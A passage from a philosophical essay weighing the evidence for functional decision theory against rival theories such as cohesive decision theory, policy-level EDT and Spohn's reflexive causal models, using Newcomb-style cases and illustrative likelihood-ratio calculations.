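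It is proper to design a problem to separate two theories. Physicists do the same with experiments, but they can't choose how an experiment comes out. A philosopher can think of a case, find that her theory gives an unattractive answer, and leave the case out of the paper without any intention to mislead. If a theory matches people's judgements only half the time, an advocate who tried eighteen cases could still report nine successes.

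Cases that a theory wasn't designed around test it better. Schwarz devised Procreation and MacAskill devised Bomb in response to FDT, and both think its answers are plainly wrong. Some of FDT's defenders accept those answers, but they usually argue for them from the theory or from the average payoff, and they don't claim that most people would find them obvious.

FDT's proponents also excluded some problems in advance as unfair, which leaves fewer cases that could count against the theory. Such an exclusion can be justified, but the reason for it must apply equally to the problems where FDT succeeds.

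Random Coin is better evidence for FDT than most of the problems. Ahmed published his version in 2014, four years after Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, and FDT handles it without special adjustment, but so does EDT.

### Rivals that make the same choices

Standard EDT and CDT don't give FDT's answer to every problem, but other theories come close. Yudkowsky and Soares name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier among those who had explored similar ideas.

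Meacham proposes cohesive decision theory. Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it roughly as the rule that you should act as you would have committed yourself to act at birth, if you could have, before anyone had predicted anything. It recommends one-boxing because that fits the early plan, not because it is good news. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, which differ in how the agent evaluates the plans.

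On the causal version, if every forecast happens during the agent's life, she would have bound herself to eat the chocolate, ignore the termite letter, take one box in both the opaque and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, refuse the blackmailer, pay the driver, buy the coin and climb Olympus. FDT makes the same choices, but she reaches them without supposing that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't.

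The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder because the answer depends on how the other twin came about. If the other twin is a copy made of her last week, the copy would have inherited her early commitment, so she cooperates. If the two have always been separate, committing herself would not have affected the other twin, so she defects. The theory also disagrees with FDT about Bomb if the predictor died before the agent was born. No commitment of hers could then have affected the forecast, so she pays the $100 and takes Right.

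The other close rival is EDT applied to policies instead of acts. The three theories come apart in only a few places:

| | Chocolate | Twins separate from the start | Bomb, with the forecast made before her birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | Eat | Cooperate | Left |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | Eat | Defect | Right |
| EDT applied to policies | Eat, if the tickle defence works | Cooperate | Left |

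Readers have a reason to prefer FDT to the causal cohesive theory if they are sure that separate twins should cooperate, and a reason to prefer the cohesive theory if they are sure that nobody should choose to burn to death. The chocolate case distinguishes FDT from policy-level EDT only if the tickle defence fails, and that defence works well for ordinary cravings. The blackmail, hitchhiker and transparent-box problems, in which FDT looks most distinctive, don't distinguish it from either rival.

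Gauthier's 1986 view would also give many of the verdicts in the FDT column. As Greene quotes it, a disposition is rational if the person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any alternative. According to a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, which includes Greene's essay, Greene's own approach likewise recommends taking one box when both are transparent, if we apply it to dispositions. But both views depend on what difference having another disposition would make. Like the causal cohesive theory, they need more than causation to explain why an agent should cooperate with a twin whom her disposition can't affect.

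In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that causal theorists should take one box without giving up CDT. An ordinary causal model of a decision leaves out the causes of the act. Spohn uses "reflexive" models, which add the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as causes of what she does. In Newcomb's problem, these also influence the forecast, so the model can connect how she decides with the contents of the box. The resulting graph looks much like FDT's, with a mental state in place of a function's output.

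Spohn applies the same models to the toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, so there seems to be no reason to drink. Spohn argues that drinking can be rational. He has also extended the approach to games, where it can support cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

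*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with another justification for taking one box. It adds non-causal knowledge to a causal graph, as FDT does with its arrows for subjunctive dependence.

Philosophers working independently from different starting points arrived at similar advice. Their agreement gives some support to the advice but less to FDT, because an agent can follow most of the advice without accepting FDT's account of why it is correct.

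### How many tests does the table contain?

A calculation shows how much depends on whether the problems are independent tests. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose a correct theory is certain to match the right judgement about each problem, while an incorrect theory has an even chance each time. Take nine problems that FDT's defenders count as successes: chocolate, the termite letter, Newcomb's problem, the twins, the coin, Olympus, blackmail, the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. If the results are independent, nine matches are

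2⁹ = 512

times as likely if FDT is correct as if it isn't. Someone who began by giving FDT a 1% chance of being correct should raise this to about 84%. With only three independent successes, the ratio is 2³ = 8, and the 1% rises to about 7%.

Several of the nine problems are clearly related. Lewis argued that the twin prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker's problem is equivalent to the transparent boxes. Greene mentions another link. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend the principle that you should choose an option now if you can tell that you would prefer it however the missing facts turned out. Anyone who accepts this should treat Newcomb's problem the same way whether or not they can see into the boxes.

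If each group in the table tests one idea, there are three tests. A theory has to ignore mere symptoms, take account of predictors and copies, and stick to a good policy after seeing how things turned out. Most of its other successes follow from doing these three things.

But three independent tests is probably too few. The tickle defence can stop an EDT agent from giving up chocolate but can't stop her from paying the termite predictor, so those two problems don't test exactly the same thing. Spencer and Wells take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but reject CDT's advice in a case very like Random Coin. If the nine problems count as about five independent tests, the ratio is 32 to 1.

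All these ratios assume that we know the right answers. Suppose instead that people's judgements about such strange cases are right only 60% of the time. If FDT is correct, it has a 60% chance of matching each judgement, compared with 50% if it has no connection with the truth. Each match therefore favours FDT by only 1.2 to 1 (0.6 ÷ 0.5). Nine independent matches favour it by about 5 to 1, and three by about 1.7 to 1. Doubt about the judgements weakens the evidence about as much as overlap between the problems does.

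The calculation also assumes that FDT could have failed the test problems. Yudkowsky designed its predecessor to take one box in Newcomb's problem while still ignoring correlations in which an act is only a symptom. A theory built to give a particular answer will give it whether or not the theory is true, so the match alone is not evidence either way. Only problems that played no part in the design can count fully as evidence.

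A causal theorist will also say she expected a list like this. Schwarz opens his critique by saying that, according to standard lore in decision theory, it is sometimes better to be irrational. His examples are blackmail, the twins and the transparent boxes. If CDT is correct, there should still be problems where its followers end up with less money because of how others respond to them. Finding more such problems doesn't make CDT less likely to be correct, unless we have a separate reason to think a rational agent would have avoided the loss.

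### One rule against a list of patches

A theory can gain support from fitting known answers well, even if its authors designed it to fit them. But a list that just recorded the nine judgements ("take one box, eat the chocolate, refuse the blackmailer" and so on) would also match them perfectly, and it would be no help with a tenth problem.

FDT applies the same rule to all nine problems, and Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that it needs no special adjustment for each one. The problems involve illness, money, extortion and death, and only some have a predictor. One short rule would be unlikely to produce attractive answers to all of them by luck. This is the best reason to count the table as evidence, and it holds even if Yudkowsky and Soares knew the answers beforehand.

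How surprising the agreement is depends on how much freedom the rule leaves. Nine problems with two options each allow 512 possible combinations of answers. A rule with nothing to adjust can produce only one. But each arrow that a theorist is free to draw or omit in a graph may double the number of combinations she can produce. With nine such arrows she could produce all 512, and FDT would then be equivalent to a list of case-by-case fixes.

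FDT does put some limits on which arrows to draw. The idea that copies and models vary with the original is a reason to draw an arrow to a twin or a simulating predictor, but not to termites. Psychopath Button leaves more freedom, because FDT's proponents had two plausible graphs and chose the one that gives the popular answer. So the nine successes are some evidence for FDT, but weaker evidence than if the formula alone had produced them.

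The argument from simplicity is stronger against a list of patches for individual problems than against serious rivals. Standard EDT and CDT each have one short rule. So do the cohesive theory and policy-level EDT, which make nearly all the same choices as FDT.

### Support from general principles

Schwarz objects that FDT's defenders write as though the older theories also rested only on intuitions about cases. There are arguments for EDT and CDT that don't mention predictors or lesions.

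For EDT, the support comes from an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's about how much an agent should want something to be true. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be possibilities of which exactly one is true. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the consequence

U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ | A) + U(A and S₂) × P(S₂ | A) + …

The value of A is the average value of the different ways A could be true, weighted by their probability given A. If Coco eats the chocolate, he either gets a headache (10 − 100 = −90) or doesn't (10). The value of "Coco eats" is therefore 0.443 × (−90) + 0.557 × 10, or about −34.3, which is also its expected value under EDT. Schwarz notes that even causal theorists tend to accept this principle. They object to inferring whether Coco should eat from how welcome it would be if he did.

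CDT is supported by the dominance argument and Joyce's representation theorem, which FDT may not be able to use. Schwarz asks which of CDT's conditions on preference Yudkowsky and Soares reject. The lower part of the table suggests that they may reject the ordinary preference for more over less, since their agent sometimes turns down an option that she knows will give her more, as when she pays the driver or refuses to pay a blackmailer who has misjudged her. They need a general argument for giving up this preference in such situations, not just another example of the same kind.

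Greene doesn't think a theory has to start from axioms. He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, neither word is better, so players should pick at random, which wins half the time. In experiments, a large majority say "heads", so they win much more often. No axiom of rational choice singles out "heads", but Schelling thought that whatever rule works best in such a game is rational, however people justify it.

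On this view, FDT could do without a representation theorem if its followers reliably did better. Both players in Schelling's game agree on what counts as winning. But the person who refuses to pay $1 and loses $1,000,000 and the critic who calls her irrational can disagree about whether her policy succeeded, even if they agree on every probability and payoff.
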